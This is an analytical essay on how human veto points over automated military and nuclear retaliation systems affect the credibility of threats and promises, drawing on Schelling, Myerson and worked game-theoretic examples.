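# Human Veto Points and the Credibility of Threats and Promises in AI-Mediated Conflict

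## Threats, promises and the person who can stop them

A human veto point is a step at which an identified person can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. In crises between states, the action is often a strike, and machines now do much of the work that leads up to one. Software detects incoming attacks in sensor data or recommends a response, and some weapons can find and hit a target without further instruction. Sensors and software make mistakes, and a veto point gives someone the chance to catch them.

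States try to influence one another with threats (attack us and we will strike back) and promises (withdraw and we will end the blockade), but neither has much effect on a rival who does not believe it. The credibility of a threat or promise is how likely the other side thinks the state is to carry it out. Someone who can stop a mistaken strike can usually stop a threatened one too, so a rival weighing the threat has to guess what that person would do. Most of the theory that bears on this guess comes from the Cold War, when the United States threatened nuclear war to defend countries overseas and could not be sure that others believed it.

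### A threat that would ruin the threatener

In a game with two players and two moves, a challenger decides whether to attack something the defender values, such as an ally's territory. If the challenger attacks, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and retaliation starts a war that ruins both.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −10 |
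| Attack, retaliation | −100 | −100 |

The challenger's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do after an attack. An attack leaves the defender down 10. If the defender retaliated, it would lose another 90 without recovering the 10, so it does nothing. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks. Announcing beforehand that it would certainly retaliate does not help the defender, because the announcement changes none of these payoffs.

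The challenger would not attack if it saw even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. If it thinks retaliation has probability p, attacking is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the game as written, though, the challenger has no reason to think retaliation is possible.

Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring this kind of reasoning into the study of war, opened "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), with a real example of the problem. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) describes the American policy of "massive retaliation", announced in 1954, as a choice between suicide and surrender. If Moscow expected a president to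 prefer surrendering an ally's territory, the threat would do little to deter it.

Real defenders may have more at stake than the table includes. If a government abandons one ally, its rivals may stop believing its promises to others, and Schelling thought this was the main reason for many of the United States' commitments. If the defender's total loss from backing down exceeds 100, retaliation becomes the better choice and the threat is credible as it stands.

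### Burned bridges and the last clear chance

Where the stakes alone do not make the threat believable, Schelling advises the defender to get rid of one of its own options. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps coming, and the enemy knows this. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to plan for a fight. In the game above, burning the bridge deletes the middle row. The challenger now compares 0 with −100 and stays home, and the defender gets 0 instead of −10.

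In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyzes a crisis in which either side may escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. When neither side can commit in advance, Slantchev's preferred prediction is that each escalates one time in five, so both escalate 4 percent of the time and each side loses 0.2 on average. A side that first makes itself unable to back down gains 1, because the other gives way. The constraint must be observable and irreversible. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday device goes off automatically after a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, but it deters nobody because the Soviet government has not told the Americans about it.

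Schelling took his name for the resulting position, the "last clear chance", from the law of accidents. In *Davies v. Mann*, an English case of 1842, the plaintiff had illegally left a donkey fettered on a public highway, and the defendant ran it over while driving a wagon at a "smartish" pace, according to H2O's *Davies v. Mann* (2018), an online casebook entry. Both were at fault, but only the driver could still have prevented the collision. The rule that grew out of the case put the whole loss on whoever had the last clear chance to avoid it. The rule also applied to plaintiffs, so a careless plaintiff who had the last chance recovered nothing, as the Alberta Law Reform Institute explained when it recommended abolishing the rule.

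Courts used the doctrine to decide who pays after a crash, but Schelling was interested in what happens before it. When both sides fear a collision, the one that can no longer turn aside often has the advantage, because the other has to swerve. Khrushchev supposedly liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When reminded that it was not worth one to the Soviet Union either, he is said to have replied, "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

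### Tying hands and sinking costs

Burning a bridge is an extreme case of tying hands, which means making it impossible or damaging to go back on a commitment. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) contrasts this with sinking costs. A leader who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because the money is spent whether or not a challenge comes. Voters punish a leader who publicly threatens war only if the leader fails to follow through, and political scientists call this punishment audience costs. In the table, tying hands lowers the defender's −10 towards −100 or below it. Sinking a cost takes the same amount off every row, so it does not change the defender's last decision. It can still persuade, because a government that cared little would not have spent the money.

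Many real measures both tie hands and sink costs. Slantchev argues elsewhere that mobilisation does both, partly because troops already in place improve the odds of winning. In a survey experiment on members of the Israeli Knesset, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both kinds of signal shaped their judgments of another side's resolve. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), low-cost hand-tying persuaded no better than free talk, but high-cost hand-tying persuaded better. If that carries over to weapons, a rule forbidding human interference that a minister could waive with a phone call would probably add very little credibility.

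Reiter objects to this whole literature because, he argues, states hardly ever tie their hands over going to war. He grants that some methods of doing so would work, but thinks leaders avoid them for that reason and prefer to sink costs, since a leader with no choice can end up in the wrong war. One of the five methods he examines is handing the decision to a computer, which he argues no state has done, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation. If he is right, most threats in international politics are ones that some person could still call off, and the interesting question is how believable such threats can be.

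### Preventing an act and forcing one

Burning bridges to rule out retreat suits deterrence, which uses a threat to prevent an action. The defender takes its position and waits for the challenger to move. Compellence, Schelling's term for using a threat to bring about an action, is harder. Anyone can block a street by parking across it. To make the parked car move by threatening to ram it, a second driver must be going too fast to stop but still leave the parked driver time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, and often a punishment that continues until the rival gives in.

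Deterrent and compellent threats both need an assurance, an open or implied promise not to harm the other side if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who expects to be safe standing still. In deterrence, each day that nobody shoots helps confirm the assurance. In compellence, the rival has to trust that the punishment will end when it complies and that no second demand will follow. Somebody must therefore be able to stop the punishment, because a target has no reason to concede if the bombardment would continue anyway.

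Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. The temptation to back out of a promise therefore comes after the other side has done its part. A person who can hold up an agreed withdrawal at that point is as much of a problem for the promise as someone reluctant to retaliate is for a threat.

### What counts as a veto point

The definition at the start is narrow because it requires that the action would otherwise go ahead. This separates a veto from the authority to start something. If only the president may order a strike and gives no order, there is no strike to veto. An officer who can abort the strike after the order has gone out does hold a veto, even though that officer could not have launched it.

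An approval step is also a veto point, though a less clear-cut one. Suppose a system has detected an attack, chosen a target and readied a missile, and is waiting for a colonel's consent. The colonel can stop a process that other people and machines have started and, unusually for a veto, can do so by doing nothing.

Advice is weaker, because a commander can ignore it and the strike still goes ahead. Review after the fact can lead to punishment and change later decisions, but it comes too late to stop this one. A single bill can contain several of these powers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence authorisation act that the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026. The act would require autonomous weapons to include methods for intervention or termination, which are veto points. It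 would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses, both of which support review. Its ban on using AI for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch concerns the authority to start.

A veto also applies to a particular action, and people easily mistake which one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), current Pentagon policy requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This requirement lets each official keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but it doesn't give them any power over a shot the weapon takes two years later.

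### In, on and out of the loop

A person's place in the process is usually described in relation to "the loop". With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. The Congressional Research Service's example is the "fire and forget" missile, which uses autonomous functions to reach a target that an operator has selected. The operator's veto comes before launch, after which the missile needs no further input.

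With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a person intervenes. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that operators can override but that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". Breaking Defense discusses one example, supervised guns that defend unmanned vehicles against incoming equipment.

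A weapon with the human *out* of the loop selects and engages targets with nobody able to intervene. Landmines are a crude example, although the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them. Once someone has laid a mine, nobody decides when it explodes. Schelling used the minefield to illustrate deterrence because whoever lays one then only has to wait.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require any of these arrangements. The Congressional Research Service notes that human judgment here does not mean manual control. A commander's judgment about when and where to deploy a weapon can satisfy the requirement even if nobody could stop a given shot.

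### The puzzle

Suppose a machine in the retaliation game fires back automatically whenever it detects an attack, and the challenger knows this. The machine acts as a burned bridge, so the challenger doesn't attack. Giving one person the power to stop the machine restores the middle row of the table. Once an attack has landed, that person must choose between −10 and −100, and the challenger can work out which looks better. The defender's side again has the last clear chance, and with it the pressure to give way, so a rival might well try something small to see what happens.

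The table assumes that the defender always knows whether an attack has occurred, so it leaves out another defect of full automation. Slantchev notes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere. With full automation, a false alarm changes each side's payoff from 0 to −100. Even a 1 percent chance of that per year adds up to roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one accidental war in fifty years. A person with the power to stop retaliation weakens the threat, but would also be there to recognize the false alarm.

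Which effect is stronger depends mostly on two features of the veto, the first of which is what it blocks. A veto over striking casts doubt on retaliation, but a veto over concessions can make a refusal to concede easier to believe. In Slantchev's example, a president tells Soviet negotiators that they must offer more because a hawkish Congress would never ratify the terms they want.

Using a veto takes time, information and willingness, and a procedure can name a veto holder who has none of them. An officer who has ten seconds to decide and sees only the machine's conclusion formally holds a veto but lacks the time and information to use it. A rival who knows this may treat the system as automatic, and the officer would probably not stop the system from acting on a false alarm.

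## When a veto weakens a threat of certain retaliation, and when it strengthens it

The argument that a human veto weakens an automatic threat of retaliation has four steps:

1. Once an attack has landed, retaliation costs the defender a great deal and recovers nothing.
2. A person with the power to cancel retaliation will see this when the time comes, and will cancel.
3. The rival can work out beforehand that the person will cancel.
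4. The rival therefore expects no retaliation, and the threat does not hold it back.

This argument holds in the retaliation game, where the defender never retaliates out of anger and the challenger knows the payoffs. Outside the game, each step is only partly true, so the conclusion is weaker. A rival facing a person expects retaliation some of the time, though probably less often than it would from a machine.

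People retaliate even when they have nothing to gain by it. An essay on Schelling at Arms Control Wonk (2017) argues that promising to answer a strategic nuclear attack in kind "just isn't that hard" because vengeance is such a powerful motive. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, draws on research into the psychology of revenge to make a similar point about second strikes, which cannot undo the catastrophe that provokes them. The desire for revenge adds less credibility to threats made in defense of allies, which worried Schelling most. A president who has just lost Chicago may well want revenge, but if an ally has lost a province and every American city is still standing, the president is probably less angry and has far more left to lose.

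The political scientist Zagare (2023) argues that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself, because it needs players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring someone else. He quotes Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear deterrence, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational" if attacked. The objection applies to threats that a person has to carry out, but largely not to threats that a machine carries out, because the defender then has to be rational only once, in peacetime, when it decides to build the machine. In *The Art of Commitment* Schelling says that if the United States could credibly arrange to have no choice about carrying out a threat, it "would not even be crazy to arrange it so", provided the Soviets understood what would follow if they broke the rules and were in control of themselves.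 Giving someone a veto over the machine brings Zagare's problem back, because the defender again needs a person who will let ruinous retaliation go ahead after deterrence has failed.

Schelling also thought that rivals would guess what such a person would do. He expected the Soviets to assume that the Americans would think it over and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that a threatener should normally say that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it "has kept the power of decision". If the rival then goes ahead and the threatener does nothing, the rival learns that the threatener prefers to do nothing when it has a clear choice. A state that advertises a human veto over retaliation is, in effect, saying only that it may retaliate.

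### Khrushchev's automatic rockets

On June 23, 1959, Nikita Khrushchev hosted Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, for lunch at a dacha outside Moscow. Khrushchev grew heated when they discussed Berlin, where the Western powers kept about 11,000 troops inside Soviet-controlled territory. He said he would end Western rights in the city and that any tanks sent to defend them would burn. If the Americans started a war, he said, "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically". This wording comes from notes by Charles Thayer, who accompanied Harriman, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. In Harriman's own account in *Life* magazine, which Schelling quotes, Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus, a detail missing from Thayer's notes.

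Thayer's notes do not describe any device that would have launched the rockets, so the claim rested on Khrushchev's word. The U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that, on the drive to the dacha, Khrushchev readily agreed with Harriman that his word was law, then added that "there is no law you can't get around". He was explaining why he had trouble collecting shoddy machinery for an exhibition meant to shame its makers. But an order that rockets must fly would also have been his own law, so he could presumably have got around it.

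Pierre Gallois, a French general and critic of American strategy, admired the performance. He doubted that Moscow would fire at Washington over Berlin, but thought the United States needed the same kind of blind commitment. Schelling was sceptical. He allowed that the chorus might intimidate somebody important a little, but thought a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should get "something a little less idiosyncratic" for its money. A government that has to appear responsible in its foreign policy cannot keep seeming impetuous about its gravest decisions. He wanted a sequence of threatened responses that rivals could find persuasive without having to guess a president's temper.

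Schelling did not think such displays were worthless, though. On October 22, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This contradicted Kennedy's policy of keeping responses proportional to the provocation. Schelling thought the announcement nevertheless made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely, since officials would have read it as policy. He also said a government would be more likely to respond this way on impulse than after reflection. A veto holder with time to reflect would therefore make such a threat harder to believe.

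Schelling's examples of arrangements that actually removed someone's power to decide are in a footnote, and they involve soldiers rather than machines. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that the country would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. These orders deprived the two governments of a veto over resistance. Schelling thought they were probably meant for discipline and morale but could also make resistance more credible to an attacker. He warned that such techniques could be "quite dangerous". Officers who treat every order to stop as false will also ignore a genuine ceasefire.

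### Conditionality

The game theorist Roger Myerson argues that a rival has to consider what will happen if it behaves as well as what will happen if it attacks. His central claim, in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), is that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of carrying it out after a provocation minus the probability of carrying it out without one. This difference is the threat's conditionality. If a rival expects the same treatment whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to behave, however certain or severe the punishment.

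The condition for deterrence follows from comparing the rival's two options. Suppose the rival gains G by provoking and suffers harm H if the defender strikes. If it provokes, it expects G − P(strike after provocation) × H. If it does not provoke, it may still get hit, because of a false alarm or because the defender attacks without cause, so it expects −P(strike without provocation) × H. The rival holds back if

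(P(strike after provocation) − P(strike without provocation)) × H > G.

Dividing both sides by H shows that conditionality has to exceed the ratio of the rival's gain to the harm it would suffer. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, reach the same condition in a model of cyberattacks where the defender cannot be sure who attacked or whether anyone did. With the harm of retaliation set to 1, an attacker goes ahead only if its gain is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.

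Schelling saw part of this. He noted that a watchdog may bite people who are only walking past, and assumed that a dog readier to bite trespassers would be readier to bite passers-by in the same proportion. Because each accidental bite is bad for the owner, he derived an upper limit on how ready to bite the dog should be. He did not adjust the lower limit, the readiness needed to keep trespassers out, to account for accidents. By Myerson's measure, the lower limit must rise too, because people who expect to be bitten on the pavement have less reason to stay out of the garden. A dog that bites nine in ten trespassers and three in ten passers-by has a conditionality of only 0.6.

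Myerson uses the idea to distinguish two reputations that people often confuse. A leader who seems willing to bear terrible costs after a provocation raises only the probability of war if provoked. Myerson calls this willingness "a kind of rational craziness". A leader who seems liable to start a war at any time, without clear reason, also raises the probability of war if not provoked. This probably adds little deterrence and leads frightened allies to look for protection elsewhere. Khrushchev's heated remark was of the first, useful kind, because he threatened to launch the rockets only if the Americans started a war.

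Myerson expects weak states to have more difficulty convincing others that they would fight, and powerful states to have more difficulty convincing others that they would not. A powerful state can attack at less risk to itself, so its rivals may suspect that it will strike whatever they do. In an earlier monograph, *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* (2007), Myerson concluded that international restraints on a great power's use of force may increase the influence that its forces give it. By the same reasoning, a domestic veto over unprovoked strikes might make a powerful state's threats more effective.

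### Adding a veto

Myerson does not discuss human vetoes. The extension that follows is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an automated system orders a strike with probability d after a provocation, and with probability f when the rival has done nothing. A person reviews each order and can cancel it. This person cancels genuine orders with probability v1 and mistaken ones with probability v0. A provocation now leads to a strike with probability d(1 − v1), and an innocent rival gets hit with probability f(1 − v0), so conditionality is

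d(1 − v1) − f(1 − v0).

Without the person, conditionality was d − f. The veto changes it by f·v0 − d·v1, so it strengthens the threat only if f·v0 is greater than d·v1. This means the person has to lower the probability of an undeserved strike by more than that of a deserved one.

The four-step argument corresponds to f = 0. If the system never orders a mistaken strike, every cancelled order weakens the threat. Under the formula, a veto can add at most f to conditionality, which happens when the person stops every mistaken strike and no genuine one. It cannot add more because a person who can only cancel orders cannot order a strike that the system failed to order after a real attack.

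The two cases below have the same rival, whose gain from provoking is 0.7 times the harm that a strike would do it.

| | Accurate system | Error-prone system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders a strike after a provocation (d) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Orders a strike without one (f) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Person cancels genuine orders (v1) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Person cancels mistaken orders (v0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Conditionality without the veto | 0.97 | 0.60 |
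| Conditionality with the veto | 0.592 | 0.78 |
| Conditionality needed to deter | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the accurate system, the person lowers the probability of an undeserved strike by 0.018 (0.02 × 0.9) and of a deserved one by 0.396 (0.99 × 0.4). Conditionality drops from 0.97 to 0.592, and the rival goes ahead. With the error-prone system, the person lowers the probability of an undeserved strike by 0.27 and of a deserved one by 0.09. Conditionality rises from 0.60 to 0.78, so a threat that would have failed now works.

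The two columns differ in the person as well as the system, so it is useful to swap the people. If the reluctant person from the first column reviews the error-prone system's orders, conditionality falls from 0.60 to 0.51. If the more willing person from the second column reviews the accurate system's orders, it falls from 0.97 to 0.889, which is still enough to deter. So the reluctant person weakens the threat with either system, while the willing one strengthens it only when the system makes many mistakes. The values of v1 and v0 are invented, so how often people actually cancel a machine's orders remains an empirical question.

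A veto can weaken a threat without making it fail. With the accurate system, canceling more than 1.8 percent of genuine orders reduces conditionality, but the threat still works until cancellations reach about 29 percent. That limit also depends on the rival. In the retaliation game, a 1-in-11 chance of retaliation was enough to deter the challenger. Against a challenger like that, the person could cancel about 90 percent of genuine orders before the accurate system's threat stopped working. A ratio of 0.7 describes a rival with a lot to gain, or a fairly mild punishment, such as a cyberattack in reply to a cyberattack.

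### The person has to be able to tell the difference

If the person cancels genuine and mistaken orders equally often, v1 and v0 both equal v, and conditionality becomes (1 − v)(d − f). This is smaller than d − f whenever v is above zero and the system is more likely to strike after a provocation than without one. An officer who approves every order leaves the error-prone system's conditionality at 0.60, while one who decides each order by coin toss cuts it to 0.30.

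A person who has some ability to tell mistaken orders from genuine ones may still weaken the threat. The veto strengthens it only if the ratio of v0 to v1 exceeds the ratio of d to f. With the error-prone system, the person must be more than three times as likely to cancel a mistaken order as a genuine one. With the accurate system, they must be more than 49.5 times as likely. An officer who sees only the machine's conclusion has no way to treat mistaken orders differently from genuine ones, so any willingness to cancel weakens the threat.

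In cyberspace, f might be high because attacks can be misattributed, and a strike that answers somebody else's attack is undeserved from the rival's point of view. In 1998, Baliga and colleagues recount, the U.S. Defense Department found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a simulated attack by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party. A system that retaliated automatically on evidence like this would hit innocent parties fairly often, and a person who waited a few days would catch some of the errors.

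However, more evidence does not always make the person better at upholding the threat. Baliga and colleagues give an example with one attacker, whose gain from attacking is a third of the harm it suffers from retaliation. An alarm goes off after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of periods without one. After an alarm, the defender is willing to retaliate only if an attack is at least as likely as not to have occurred. In equilibrium it retaliates after two alarms in three. Attacking therefore raises the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3. This makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and it attacks one time in four.

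The defender then gets better at forensics. After a quarter of all attacks, it can now find a snippet of code that proves guilt, and it always retaliates when it does. But when an alarm goes off and there is no snippet, the defender has more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates after only one such alarm in three. The attacker responds by attacking more often than before, one time in three. The example does not include a machine with a human veto, but a person reviewing a machine's orders would reason the same way. Better evidence would help them cancel mistaken orders, but it would also lead them to cancel justified ones when the proof was missing.

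The remedy in the model is for the defender to bind itself in advance. In the first version of the example, a defender that committed itself to answer slightly more than two alarms in three would stop the attacks altogether, but it would hit an innocent party in about one quiet period out of six. Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model commitment makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more. The best rule may still answer some ambiguous alarms less often than an unconstrained defender would, because a larger share of them are false when attacks become rarer. An armed service can make such a commitment without a machine by announcing a doctrine and punishing commanders who depart from it.

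A rival can also interfere with the machine directly. Johnson lists data poisoning, spoofing and false-flag operations among the ways someone could set off an automated launch system or stop it from working. Myerson argues that no finite wording of an exact trigger can capture everything the defender wants to prevent, so a rival may find an act that does as much harm without meeting the stated conditions. A veto holder can cancel the response to a spoofed attack, but the veto doesn't help against a harmful act that the trigger fails to cover.

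### Time, beliefs and the cost of a mistake

The formula compares two probabilities, and both must cover the same stretch of time. This is easy to get wrong because false alarms accumulate over the years while serious provocations are rare. If the accurate system's 0.02 is the chance of a mistaken strike per year, the chance of at least one over thirty years, with nobody to catch the mistakes, is about 45 percent. If the rival provokes once in that time, the provocation changes the outcome only if no mistaken strike would have happened anyway, so the conditionality over the whole period is 0.99 × 0.55, or about 0.54.

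With the reluctant person back in place, cancelling 40 percent of genuine orders, the yearly chance of a mistaken strike falls to 0.002, or about 6 percent over thirty years, and conditionality is 0.594 × 0.94, or about 0.56. This person ruined the threat when mistakes were counted over one year but improves it very slightly when they are counted over thirty, although thirty-year conditionality is below 0.7 with or without the person. The right period depends on what the rival is deciding. A government considering seizing an island this week mostly cares about this week's false alarms, and Schelling thought that accidents become more likely during a crisis. A government deciding whether a long standoff is worth enduring should count the risk of a mistaken strike over decades.

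The chance that a person lets a mistaken order through also depends on how many arrive. Someone with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one will let at least one of ten through about 65 percent of the time.

Rivals also act on their beliefs, which may differ greatly from the values in the table, and states do not usually publicize their false alarms. Suppose the rival of the error-prone system thinks it never raises false alarms. The rival then sees a conditionality of 0.90 without the veto and 0.81 with it, so adding the person seems to weaken the threat, although the true figure has risen from 0.60 to 0.78. A state that hides its system's errors therefore gains no credibility from the person who catches them. If the rival also wrongly believes that the person in the second column would cancel 40 percent of genuine orders, it sees a conditionality of 0.51 and attacks. Survey experiments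 in Britain suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, though only under some conditions.

Finally, conditionality measures only the threat's effect on the rival and leaves out the harm that mistaken strikes do to the defender. Suppose the person overseeing the accurate system cancels 20 percent of genuine orders and 90 percent of mistaken ones. Conditionality drops from 0.97 to 0.79, which weakens the threat but still deters the rival, because deterrence requires only 0.7. The chance of a mistaken strike falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If such a strike starts a war in which the defender loses 100, as in the retaliation game, its expected loss from mistakes falls from 2 to 0.2, so the defender is better off with the weaker threat. Johnson (2023) saw a consensus among nuclear-armed powers, at least for the time being, that the devastation of an accidental nuclear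 exchange outweighs any benefit of automating a retaliatory launch.

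## Defaults, time limits and several veto holders

The veto holder in those examples was alive and reachable, had time to think and decided alone. A real veto holder may be dead or out of contact when a decision is due, may have only six minutes to make it, or may be one of several people who must all agree. The system's designer chooses in advance what happens if the veto holder doesn't answer, how long they get and how many others must agree, and a rival can plan around each of these choices.

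### When nobody answers

Under a fail-safe rule, the system launches nothing if the veto holder is silent or the link to them breaks. Under a fail-deadly rule, the launch then goes ahead, or at least becomes easier. A system with a human in the loop is fail-safe because it launches only with the human's approval, while one with a human on the loop is fail-deadly because it launches unless the human objects.

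The choice matters most when the rival can stop the person from deciding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would gain half as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, so it holds back if attacking raises the chance of retaliation by more than 0.5. The warning system makes no mistakes, and the person lets 80 percent of genuine orders through. The rival can seize a border province and leave the person alone, or it can first bomb the person's bunker and jam the radio links, which half the time kills or isolates the person before they can decide.

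| Chance of retaliation | Attack on the province only | Attack on the veto holder first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-safe rule | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fail-deadly rule | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With the fail-safe rule, the threat protects the province from the first kind of attack but not from the second. The second puts the person out of action half the time, and the person approves 80 percent of orders the other half, so the chance of retaliation drops to 0.4 and attacking becomes worthwhile. The veto therefore gives the rival a reason to strike the command bunker first. With the fail-deadly rule, the same opening raises the chance of retaliation to 0.9. The rival would much rather keep the person alive and able to communicate, since nobody else can call off the launch. A real fail-safe rule would probably weaken the threat less than the table suggests, because a dead leader may have a deputy, and bombing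 the capital may make the survivors angrier.

Links can also fail by accident. If this one has a 10 percent chance of doing so, conditionality for the attack on the province falls from 0.80 to 0.72 under both rules. Under the fail-safe rule, the accident matters only if an attack comes at the same time, but under the fail-deadly rule it starts a war even when nobody has attacked. Anyone designing a fail-deadly system would therefore want more evidence of an attack than the loss of the link.

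Both superpowers worried about attacks on their leaders during the Cold War. *MAD Fiction* (Blair 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, describes once-secret studies that all found a few Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Washington responded by giving some commanders authority in advance (predelegation), and Moscow built Perimeter to retaliate after a strike on its leaders. Blair, a former missile launch officer, argues that doubts about these measures left both sides too ready to strike first in a crisis. If that is right, a vulnerable command chain damages a threat by making a strike less likely after a provocation and more likely without one, because a government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate may not wait.

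Under a fail-deadly rule in a 2022 North Korean law, the country's nuclear weapons launch automatically if its command and control is endangered (Bennett, 2026, *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets, and many senior Iranian figures died. A similar opening attack on North Korea might trigger the nuclear launch it was meant to prevent. There is still an incentive to target the leadership, because the constitution that North Korea put online in November 2026 strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

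"Automatically" may not refer to a machine. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, places North Korea among the states that, early in a crisis, give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons, so the law may describe an order to officers, who could hesitate. Someone also has to judge when command and control is "endangered", and a conventional raid on a headquarters might qualify. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the government's account, as they did with Khrushchev's rockets.

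One weapon system can use both rules at different levels. American Minuteman missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, and five two-officer crews control each squadron. No crew is supposed to launch without a presidential order, so a president's silence means no launch. Once the order is out, however, Blair explains that a single crew's vote will launch the whole squadron after a timer of at least thirty minutes runs down, unless another crew vetoes it. The missiles will therefore launch if the other four crews are dead.

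### Always and never

Nuclear planners call the conflict behind these choices the always/never problem: weapons should always launch when properly ordered and never launch otherwise. Steps that help with one requirement usually hurt the other. A government that lets lower commanders fire can respond quickly even after losing its capital, but more people could then launch by mistake or on their own initiative. Requiring central approval avoids this, but it slows the response and lets an enemy prevent a launch by killing fewer people.

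The permissive action link is an attempt to get round the conflict. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* defines it as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. Soldiers without the code can store, guard and transport the weapon but cannot use it. Whoever holds the code has a fail-safe veto, because the weapon stays locked if they never send it.

If only a few places held the launch codes, they would be an excellent target, so the United States spreads the codes around. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, reports that the unlock codes travel inside the launch order, a message of about 150 characters. The Pentagon's war room and alternate command centers all have the codes, according to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Each extra center makes it harder for an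 enemy to cut the missiles off from launch orders, but it also adds a place from which someone could send an order the president never gave.

Every nuclear state has to give soldiers the ability to launch at some point, since they deliver the weapons, and Arceneaux argues that the important difference between states is when they do it. China waits until late in a crisis, which is the safest arrangement against accidents and unauthorized launches but leaves it somewhat vulnerable to a first strike. Russia, like North Korea, probably does it early. In peacetime Russia stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles and has permissive action links, but it would probably remove these locks while mobilizing, so its central controls are strongest outside a crisis. Arceneaux concludes that merely approaching Russia's red lines makes nuclear use more likely, even if nobody crosses them. A rival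 faces some of that added risk even if it stops short of the line, so the risk does less to deter crossing than its size suggests.

### Minutes to decide

A missile launched from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Most of the times below come from Knight-Boyle.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Almost immediately |
| Warning crews give a first estimate of their confidence, and officials may call the president | Within minutes |
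| Ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president hears the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The Pentagon sends the order | About 1 minute after the decision |
| American land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order arrives |
| American submarines are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after the order |
| The incoming warheads land | About 30 minutes after launch |

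Estimates differ on how much of this time the president has to decide. Blair describes exercises in which the briefing takes as little as 30 seconds and the president then has six minutes or less. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time and might leave the president no time to decide.

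Formally, nothing would launch if the president let the deadline pass. In practice, Blair writes, people up and down the chain of command work through checklists and expect the president to authorize retaliation, a pressure insiders call "jamming". Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, said that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision in favor of launching before the first enemy warhead landed. Approval becomes close to a formality because the president has very little information to distinguish a false alarm from a real attack.

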